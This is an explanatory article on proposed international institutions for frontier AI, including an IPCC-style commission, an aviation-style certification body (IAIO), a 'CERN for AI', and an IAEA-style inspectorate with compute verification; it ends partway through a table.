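# Which international institutions for advanced AI do governance researchers think achievable?

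## What kinds of international institution have researchers proposed?

International AI governance is the effort by states, companies and researchers to agree on common rules for AI and make sure others follow them. Most of the institutions that researchers have proposed since 2023 concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can pose risks to public safety. Companies train and run these models on compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres, and very few countries have enough of it. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

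People across the world can use a model that a Californian company trained, and someone who uses it to write malicious code or design a toxic chemical can do harm in a country that had no say in how the company tested it. Strict national law therefore protects a country only in part. A government may also be reluctant to regulate alone, since a rule that slows domestic companies may give foreign ones an advantage. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives both reasons for looking beyond national law. *International AI Governance*, by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that the rivalry that makes common rules useful also makes them hard to agree on, and that states differ greatly in ideology, economic system and style of government.

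Researchers have mostly borrowed from bodies that already exist in other fields. Seven come up repeatedly.

| Body | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Convenes scientists to assess climate research for governments, without prescribing policy |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Sets nuclear safety standards and inspects sites to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons |
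| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards for civil aviation and audits how well each country oversees its own |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Sets safety and pollution standards for shipping and audits the states that apply them |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and reviews countries' laws and enforcement |
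| CERN | Runs a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly |
| Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Pools public and private money to fund and bulk-buy vaccines for low-income countries |

### Eight functions, four institutions

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues listed eight jobs that might need to be done at the international level, then asked what kinds of institution could do them. Four concern research and the spread of technology: supporting safety research, building expert consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute, data and the models themselves.

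They then marked each function against four goals: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, making development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risk. Consensus-building, standard-setting and help with implementation all get a "yes" for safety. Monitoring and control of inputs get a "maybe" for safety and a "yes" for geopolitical risk, where states have reasons to undercut each other. Joint safety research and joint development of frontier AI, which people usually have in mind when they ask for a "CERN for AI", get at most a "maybe" for any goal.

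The paper groups these functions into four proposed institutions. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another was a contractor for OpenAI, so several had ties to companies that such institutions would study or regulate. The rest came mainly from universities. The researchers write that their list of functions is incomplete, and they do not argue that their "institutional grouping is the most promising".

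A **Commission on Frontier AI** would do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. It would bring experts together to assess frontier AI's capabilities, its risks and possible ways to reduce them, so that governments at least argue from the same facts. But the IPCC had a mature science to summarise. Its latest assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023. Without an established science to point to, experts would also find it harder to resist pressure from governments. Ho and colleagues also see a trade-off in membership: including experts from every region makes a commission more legitimate, but may make it harder to reach useful findings. They conclude that the aim is worthwhile in most circumstances but that the Commission might still fail to achieve it, in which case smaller and less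 official panels could respond faster. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel.

An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set international safety standards, help countries put them into law and perhaps check that they do. The main design question is how intrusive the checks should be. The least intrusive option is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. ICAO, the IMO and FATF go further and review whether a country has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive option is an inspectorate that would detect and visit large data centres, partly like the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. States are harder to persuade when the checks are more intrusive. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the paper, developed the middle option with other colleagues later in 2023 as the International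 AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries.

Ho and colleagues expect three problems for this organisation. Standard-setting is slow, and a model that counted as frontier a year ago may now be outdated and freely available. The organisation's scope is also hard to define, because billions of people already use AI in some form and only a small part of it calls for international control. The hardest problem is getting states to join. They have some evidence from finance that states may cooperate, since many countries that are not full members of FATF follow its standards because they think it in their interest. States could add pressure by making access to AI technology or compute conditional on participation, or by refusing AI imports from countries without certification, much as they refuse flights from countries that fall short of ICAO's standards.

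None of this would be enough for an agreement with higher stakes, such as limits on what states themselves may develop. Governments would fear that others were secretly cheating and that inspectors might take the host country's secrets home. In past arms control, states negotiated verification for chemical weapons, with difficulty, but failed to do so for biological weapons. The assessment of the Governance Organization is therefore conditional. It "may be valuable" if AI poses global risks of misuse and accident that no country can defend against with its own technical measures, and its effect would depend on who joins and how it sets standards.

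The proposal for a **Frontier AI Collaborative** starts from a different premise, that many societies will gain little from frontier AI if they rely on the market. Companies may neglect their languages, charge more than they can afford or refuse the deep access that local developers need. The Collaborative, a public-private partnership like Gavi, could buy or build suitable systems and distribute them. More speculatively, it could offer access to its models as a reward to countries that accept safety rules, or use the models defensively, for example to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure.

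One objection to the Collaborative is that lack of access to AI may be a smaller problem than the lack of electricity, training and local firms in some places, so the money might do more good in ordinary development work. Another is that a model strong enough to defend infrastructure against dangerous AI is probably strong enough to attack it, so the more useful the Collaborative's technology is, the less safely it can be shared. Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative may be a viable way to spread benefits, though perhaps not competitive with other ways. They say it is unclear whether it would be viable as a place to keep technology under control.

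### What a "CERN for AI" would be

Their last proposed institution is the **AI Safety Project**, a large international laboratory for technical safety research, modeled on CERN and the joint nuclear fusion experiment ITER. It would have its own compute and engineers, and would recruit leading researchers to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. The economic argument is that companies and countries acting separately are likely to underfund safety research because it is a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it.

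CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954, is an attractive precedent. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, the computer scientist Holger Hoos and a co-author credit its binding treaty with letting it grow from a modest facility into the world's leading particle physics laboratory. But people who ask for a CERN for AI want at least two different things. Some want a joint laboratory for safety research on models that companies have built, while others want a joint project to build frontier AI. These proposals face different obstacles and would probably affect risk differently.

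CERN is a poor analogy for a safety laboratory because CERN owns its accelerators, whereas frontier AI models belong to companies. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that a CERN-like body studying frontier safety would need privileged, structured access to the companies' best models. Companies have good reasons to refuse. Someone inside the laboratory could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers with less access could train an imitation on the model's outputs, or learn enough about its design to build another. Any of these would hurt the company commercially and could also give more people access to a dangerous capability.

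Ho and colleagues think careful arrangements could reduce the problem. Researchers can develop tests of dangerous capabilities, or attack a model to find its weaknesses, through the kind of interface that customers use. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires its weights, but researchers can often use older models, which companies guard less closely. The laboratory could also divide information among teams and restrict its membership. These measures are sensible, but the laboratory would still have to study the newest models mostly without access to their weights.

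The laboratory would also be difficult to staff, because safety researchers are scarce and many of the best work inside the companies that build frontier models. They may be most useful there, since they see how engineers make the systems and can object before a release. A prestigious international laboratory would draw some of them away. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, and expect the problem to ease if safety work becomes a separate profession, as it has in other industries. They conclude that it "remains to be seen" whether the Safety Project would be the most effective way to make technical progress.

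A joint project to build frontier AI would have its own models to study. The most drastic proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published on the website of the AI company Conjecture, would make the joint project the only one in the world. One closed facility would develop the most advanced systems under constant oversight, and a moratorium would halt such development everywhere else, including at all existing companies. Most proposals for joint development would only add a new developer. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has designed one such project for the European Union and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Its *Building CERN for AI* gives member countries ultimate control, with two independent expert boards to advise them, and its *CERN for AI* sets the budget at €35 billion over three years.

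In a blueprint that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries they call AI bridge powers pool compute, data and researchers in a few core facilities, share the costs and license the resulting models to members. These countries have good researchers and some compute, but not the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can buy American or Chinese systems and expose itself to data theft, worse terms of trade or a sudden cut-off, or it can hold back and fall behind. They think models that anyone may download do not solve this, because licences restrict their use and governments may stop companies from releasing the strongest ones. The blueprint's 29 authors come from many institutions besides Oxford, and one of them, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues.

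The partnership would address the safety laboratory's two problems only indirectly. It would hold the weights of its members' own models, so access to those would not be a problem, but members would know no more than before about the models of American and Chinese companies. Hiring researchers away from companies was a drawback of the laboratory, but the blueprint makes it a goal. It proposes to "call home" leading researchers, and counts 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning who come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes emigrants who now work for American companies, so it shows whom a partnership could approach but is weak evidence of who would come. Hiring them would still mean that a safety researcher who goes home to Paris or Montreal can no longer take part when a company in San Francisco decides whether to release a model.

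Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cost of a leading compute cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable. They accept that bridge powers cannot match American or Chinese spending in the short term, and are counting on cheaper methods and neglected lines of research. The partnership would still run largely on American chips. They also say that CERN, Airbus and their other precedents would need significant adapting to work at the speed AI requires.

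Governments have started something much smaller. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it begins with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners. Participating countries also plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. EFAI is expected to start work in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The blueprint projects that a single leading cluster will cost $10.8 billion that year. EFAI's founders speak of open science and of going beyond large language models, which seems wise on their budget. In January 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned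 pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that what appears to be the same project would launch in late March, about eight months before EFAI did.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that a laboratory like this would not reduce risk. It says the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety, and the version that would help, a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, will not happen. The argument depends on the essay's explicit premise that the world is short of enforcement and political will more than of research. Someone who thinks the main gap is technical will rate a well-funded laboratory higher. But the blueprint does not really contest the essay's argument, since its case rests mainly on sovereignty and economic strength. It promises responsible development and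 expects members to gain bargaining power over global rules, but it would create another frontier developer without limiting the existing ones.

Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI when he co-wrote the paper with Ho, is more hopeful about the idea. But in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he writes that the biggest obstacle is that nobody has produced a detailed plan that addresses feasibility and fits the incentives of companies and states.

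### One central body or several?

Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing organisations should take on the eight functions, and note that some would combine easily. For example, a Commission could run a Safety Project. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to examine the larger question of whether to bring most of AI governance into one institution.

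One argument for a central body is that it can have more power than many separate ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental governance has no comparable body, and its parts have worked against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. States took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Another argument is that participating in a central body takes fewer resources. Hundreds of overlapping treaties require hundreds of meetings and reports, and poorer states and civil society groups cannot keep up.

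The first objection to centralisation is that it is slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a tariff cut of 26%; in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months for a cut of 38%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property, but the trend towards slower talks is clear enough. Only 41 months separate Ho and colleagues' paper from December 2026. Cihon and colleagues add that talks on new technologies go especially slowly when a few states hold most of the stakes and when companies know more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

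A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to capture only one institution, and if it fails, the whole system fails with it. If it survives but works poorly, it may block a better institution. It must also choose between attracting many members and setting strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave it few legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. This weakened the agreement for every party, and the United States left anyway.

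Two further considerations could count for or against having several bodies. When more than one covers an issue, states go "forum shopping" for the one that suits them. Rich countries did this when they moved intellectual property from a United Nations trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to leave a stalled forum and win a ban. Separate bodies may also come to coordinate by themselves, as happened with trade agreements before they merged into the WTO, although that took decades.

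Cihon and colleagues thought a central body would be good to have if it were well designed and had a coherent mandate, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to persist and advised watching whether the separate bodies contradict each other, cooperate or fill gaps. Their evidence is a set of illustrative cases, not a systematic count of successes and failures, so it supports warnings better than predictions. It does suggest a framework that can grow in modules, with smaller groups of states agreeing on particular parts. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose a similar design, with one general convention and separate protocols for specific problems.

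Cihon and colleagues also doubt that structure is always the right thing to argue about. The WTO and the World Bank had American backing, and their strength may simply have come from that. When Cihon and colleagues wrote, the states leading in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare broadly opposed treaties on both. They thought a central institution might not have settled those disputes and could have made them more complex.

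## Could countries be certified, as they are in aviation?

An airline's home country has a regulator that licenses pilots and oversees safety. ICAO audits these regulators and publishes how far each state meets its standards, but it cannot ground an airline. The countries where the airline wants to land can refuse to let it in. If the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the rules for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum, and the European Union has a similar law.

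*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes governing frontier AI in much the same way as aviation. Its International AI Organization (IAIO) is a detailed version of one option for Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

They also borrow from shipping and finance. Ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that fails an IMO audit. FATF assesses 11 outcomes to see whether a country's rules work, and puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list.

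### From standards to certificates

The IAIO would agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would write them into its own law and apply them to its own companies. The IAIO would then check whether the country's law matches the standards and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. If both are true, the IAIO would certify the country, not its individual companies or models.

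Certified countries, not the IAIO, would impose the penalties. They would pass laws banning imports of AI products from uncertified countries, and of other goods whose supply chains involve AI from those countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. This conditional market access would serve the same purpose as the FAA's power to bar airlines.

The paper sketches one possible set of standards, based on licences. A developer would need a licence to build or release a model that takes more than, for example, 10^24 floating point operations (FLOP) to train. It would have to tell the regulator in advance about its data, hardware and training procedures, and either the developer or a third party would test for risks. Companies that train large models would also need a separate licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than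 about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too. They would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The two numbers are fairly consistent. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading AI chip in 2023, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month at 40% of their peak speed. A developer could try to split a run among several smaller data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could consider how close together the chips are and how well they are connected.

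Many countries could not afford a regulator with these skills. The IAIO would offer to monitor companies on such a country's behalf, while the country kept the power to punish them. It would also help countries fix the problems its audits found. ICAO already does this. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

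### How the pressure would work

Suppose a country called Arvenia has one successful AI company and a car industry that uses the company's model to design brakes. Arvenia has passed a licensing law, but its regulator has four employees and has never visited a data centre. The IAIO refuses to certify the country. Certified countries stop buying the company's products and Arvenian cars, because an uncertified country's AI helped to design the cars. The company cannot replace its chips when they wear out. Carmakers that had shown no interest in AI regulation start lobbying for it. The government asks the IAIO to monitor the company while it hires more inspectors, adopts the same trade rules as certified countries, and applies again.

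Arvenia gives way because it is small and sells abroad. A country with a large home market and its own chip industry would face much less pressure. The ban would also be harder to apply to software than to cars, because downloads do not pass through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this and say that export controls would have to evolve, but do not explain how.

International agreements often fail because no country wants to punish violators. A country that imposes sanctions loses trade, while every other member benefits from the enforcement, so each waits for another to act. The paper proposes making enforcement a condition of certification. A certified country that kept trading with Arvenia would risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to every other member's market. Enforcement would then be the default, and members would have to organise to avoid it. The paper treats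 this condition as optional, but Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, makes the import ban one of the IAIO's standards from the outset.

The same rule makes the arrangement fragile if a large market leaves. The remaining members would then have to ban AI imports from a country that many of their companies depend on. Some would leave too, or demand an exemption, and each departure would make staying more expensive for the rest. Trager and colleagues think the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade, which would make the agreement voluntary or end it. With AI, the exit of the United States alone might be enough, because so much of the world's AI compute is American that members who then obeyed the rule would cut themselves off from most of the industry.

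An appendix to the paper argues that import bans of this kind are, at first sight, legal. WTO agreements let states restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse for protectionism. States may also act to protect their essential security interests. Rules based on an international standard are easier to defend, and the IAIO could supply one.

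A ban might still have to pass the WTO's necessity test, which weighs the importance of the ban's goal, how much the ban contributes to that goal, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. According to the appendix, controls should pass the test if they are effective at reducing risk. This seems optimistic in Arvenia's case, because the objection is to how its government supervises the company whose model helped design its brakes, and the brakes themselves may be perfectly good. Trade restrictions usually concern the final product, and the appendix says only that they can "arguably" extend to how a producer made it.

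### Why civilian AI, and why home regulators

The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds under its own authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies lead the field. In 2022 they invested about $47 billion in AI in the United States, compared with roughly $3 billion from the federal government. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules, so adding an international layer seemed a natural next step. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so waiting for it could delay civilian rules for a very long time. They also hope that methods tested on companies will later be useful for governing military AI.

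Governments have since made the same distinction between civilian and military AI in their own laws. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's AI law exempts AI for defence and national security, leaving the details to a presidential decree. Excluding military AI makes agreement easier, but it also lets each government decide which projects count as civilian. A state that disliked the IAIO's standards could avoid them by moving its most advanced project under its defence ministry.

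Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators to the international inspectors that some people favour, as in the nuclear field, mainly to protect secrets. Anyone who checks a frontier model thoroughly may learn how its developer built it, and they believe that some states used the IAEA to pick up nuclear technology. A national regulator would act as a "firewall" between the company and the international body. It could also respond faster, because it could suspend a licence itself, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the great powers have conflicting interests and decisions take time.

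Some sensitive information would still have to cross the firewall. To set a sensible FLOP limit, the IAIO would need to know how much developers can now achieve with a given amount of computation, and a company that has found a way to train ten times more efficiently will not want that known abroad. The IAEA faced a similar problem when states began to share intelligence with it after the 1991 Gulf War. It restricted access to a few staff, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues recommend similar measures, but expect leading states to still withhold some information that would have improved the standards.

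Relying on home regulators has another drawback, which the paper treats more lightly. The IAIO would learn about a company mostly through its home government, which may want the company to succeed. In aviation, foreign governments can see crashes and respond to them. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Other governments might see no such sign of careless AI regulation until the harm was done. The paper suggests that the IAIO could track who owns specialised chips, which would give it some evidence of its own.

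### Did the national rules arrive?

The IAIO would work only if countries had national regulators for it to certify. In 2023, Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to adopt licensing "or a close substitute", together with liability for harm. By December 2026, that had happened only in part.

The EU has come fairly close to licensing the most capable AI models. Its AI Act requires their developers to test them, assess their risks and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Office can impose fines. But developers do not need permission to train or release a model. China has a form of prior approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering most generative AI services to the public. But the checks focus heavily on content and do not apply to models that a company keeps for itself. The United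 States has no federal licence for frontier models and no federal regulator to oversee them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

The lack of an American regulator is a more serious problem than the lack of licences. The IAIO could certify countries that regulate without them, but auditors would have no regulator to assess in the country with the most compute.

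Governments that have adopted compute thresholds have set them well above the paper's example. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European, Korean and Californian thresholds work.

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAIO sample rule, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | The developer needs a licence |
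| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model |
| South Korea's AI law and decree | 10^26 FLOP | The model meets one of three conditions, all of which must hold |

Trager and colleagues offered a training limit of 10^24 FLOP only as an example and said that regulators would need to adjust it. Applied today, it would cover many models that nobody considers frontier. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released for anyone to download in 2024, took about 38 times that much compute, and outside estimates put several later American models above 10^26 FLOP. California's threshold is 100 times the example limit. Governments that have set thresholds disagree on the number. The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk,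 while South Korea leaves the same model outside its regulated class.

### How much do countries agree on?

The IAIO also depends on some agreement about minimum standards. The study by Schwab and colleagues is the best available test of whether such agreement exists outside the United States and China. They examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and searched them for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

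Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of these subjects. But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The study describes this as convergence in the form of the rules but not in their legal force.

Evaluation matters most for certification, but only six of the 136 provisions on it are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's AI law, although the study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Ninety of the 136 let organisations assess themselves. Most name a kind of test without giving a threshold, a benchmark or a definition of failure, so an IAIO auditor would often have no pass mark to check.

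The study gives little support to Trager and colleagues' expectation that states would agree most readily on threats to public safety. Prohibitions cluster around manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. This may not reflect disagreement. Countries without a frontier developer may see little point in regulating how companies abroad build their models, and the study left out defence and national security law, which may contain some such rules. Still, negotiators would have few national rules to build on for the gravest dangers.

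Two of the study's observations favour the IAIO's design. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it has no legal force. Japan might therefore pass an audit that looks at results, as FATF's do, even though it would fail one based only on statutes. The study also reports an argument that the EU's AI rules will not spread abroad as its privacy rules did, because a developer can give European customers extra paperwork and everyone else the minimum. Certifying countries would make that harder, because a developer whose home country had failed the audit could not satisfy importers with better documents.

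### Do treaties with trade penalties work?

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as evidence that the incentives would work. Hoffman describes the study in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality ones. They sorted the treaties into six fields: trade and finance, security, maritime affairs, the environment, human rights and humanitarian crises.

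Only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their goals. In the other five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

Trager and colleagues conclude that agreements with a trade component, or with enforcement through trade and finance law, are the most likely to succeed. The study does not fully support this, because it sorted treaties by subject, and an AI safety agreement that uses trade bans as a punishment is not a treaty about trade. States join trade treaties largely to sell more to each other, so keeping the rules is part of what they wanted. The result on enforcement is more relevant, since losing a certificate resembles both a sanction and an expulsion. But it is a correlation, and states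 may accept strong enforcement mainly in agreements they already intend to keep. The study is better evidence that audits would achieve little without penalties, which favours the IAIO over a body that only publishes reports.

Poirier and Hoffman also report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties negotiated through United Nations agencies had no measurable effect, while those negotiated through economic bodies such as the WTO did. Larger negotiating forums seemed to produce weaker treaties. These results are less favorable to the ICAO and IMO models, since both organizations are United Nations agencies with nearly universal membership. Maritime treaties as a group had no measurable effect either, but that category is too broad to be much evidence about the IMO's audits.

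The paper has weaker direct evidence about the institutions it uses as models. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. ICAO deserves some of the credit, but aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly. Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but the paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell as a result.

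### The problem of rival powers

The comparison with aviation is weakest for the great powers. They all want planes to land safely, and the nuclear powers all want to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues doubt that their interests align as closely on AI. A government might use the IAIO's monitoring to study a rival's companies, so the rival would resist audits. The permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous AI away from smaller groups, but Trager and colleagues do not claim that this is enough.

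They therefore leave open whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations. It could be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, or a public-private partnership like Gavi. Its board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology. If that failed, aligned countries could start without the others.

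These arrangements would give leading states more say but would not make the main reward more attractive to a rival. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient, because export controls also depend on other factors, often geopolitical. China could pass every audit, and the United States might still refuse to sell it the best chips. China also has a large home market and makes its own chips, so it would lose less than most countries by staying out. An IAIO without China could still stop its members from undercutting each other's safety rules, but it would have little influence over how Chinese companies build their models.

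## Could an inspectorate like the nuclear agency check compliance?

Under the IAIO, other countries would learn about a company mostly through its home government. An international inspectorate could inspect companies directly, as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Trager and colleagues rejected this option mainly because inspectors might take secrets back to their own countries. Anyone who proposes it therefore has to explain how an inspector could check a data centre without learning what is on its chips.

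Under IAEA safeguards, countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they hold and where they keep it. Inspectors visit these sites to measure the material, check each building against its plans and maintain surveillance. To find undeclared sites, inspectors receive tips from national intelligence agencies, analyse their own more limited information and then investigate suspicious places, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

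For decades the safeguards concentrated on declared sites, and inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments responded by greatly strengthening the system, including through agreements called Additional Protocols, which make it much easier to inspect a suspicious site. Baker finds no known major failure since then where these agreements apply. That is encouraging, but few states have attempted a serious violation, and a programme that stayed secret would not be counted among the known failures.

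The wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has had mixed results. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten that have ever acquired it, including South Africa, which later gave it up. But Atoms for Peace, the American initiative that spread civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation, though it also produced many parts of today's controls.

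### What carries over to AI

Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style regime may suit AI if the technology poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. People disagree about the first condition, but training a frontier model clearly meets the other two. The chips needed for training come from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory used with them. By one measure, this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

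A trained model, however, is a file that people can copy. Inspectors could watch a company train it and monitor the large data centres that run it, but they could not recall a leaked copy. Chips are also harder to track than uranium. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that border detectors can pick up radioactive material, but AI chips give off nothing comparable. Millions of these chips are already in commercial data centres around the world.

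The IAEA is also a weak precedent for inspecting the leading powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and the agency mainly checks that other countries do not acquire them. With AI, the data centres that most need checking are in the United States and China. A closer precedent is the series of treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals, told each other where their nuclear bases were, and accepted inspections by the other side. Great powers can evidently accept intrusive checks, but these two did so over weapons that both already feared, and they did not leave the inspections to an international agency.

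### An agency and a chip agreement

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would copy the IAEA's dual mandate. It would help countries use frontier AI and share in its benefits, and it would check that companies develop it safely. Unlike the IAIO, which would certify countries, this agency would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself, though Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

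The AI agency would grow out of existing cooperation. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would first agree on how to test them, and governments would turn the results into common safeguards at international summits. The first checks would be mild, such as comparing a company's published safety policy with what it does. Trials of remote monitoring and data centre audits would come later. The IAEA's safeguards also started small, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

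Belfield proposes supporting the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. A country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Chipmakers would give each chip a unique identity, and a registry would record where each one went. The import condition is a narrower version of the IAIO's conditional market access, and it too would put little pressure on China or the United States.

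Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. This reply is good as long as frontier training needs huge concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if that changed.

### What would inspectors have to establish?

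Mauricio Baker, who wrote the nuclear study, later led a much more detailed report on AI with colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to computing. Inspectors would have to establish that all declared uses of AI compute follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses.

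Inspectors need to make two checks on declared uses and two on undeclared uses, and an agreement is roughly as strong as the weakest of the four. For declared uses, they need to know whether a developer trained and ran its model as it claims, and whether the model meets the agreed requirements, for example by passing a test for help with biological weapons. For undeclared uses, they need to know whether a known data centre is doing work that nobody reported, and whether anyone has a large data centre or collection of chips that nobody reported. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so the checks would not affect most businesses and academics.

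Baker and colleagues describe six ways of gathering the evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep a signed record of what they run | Today's features are unlikely to withstand a determined state |
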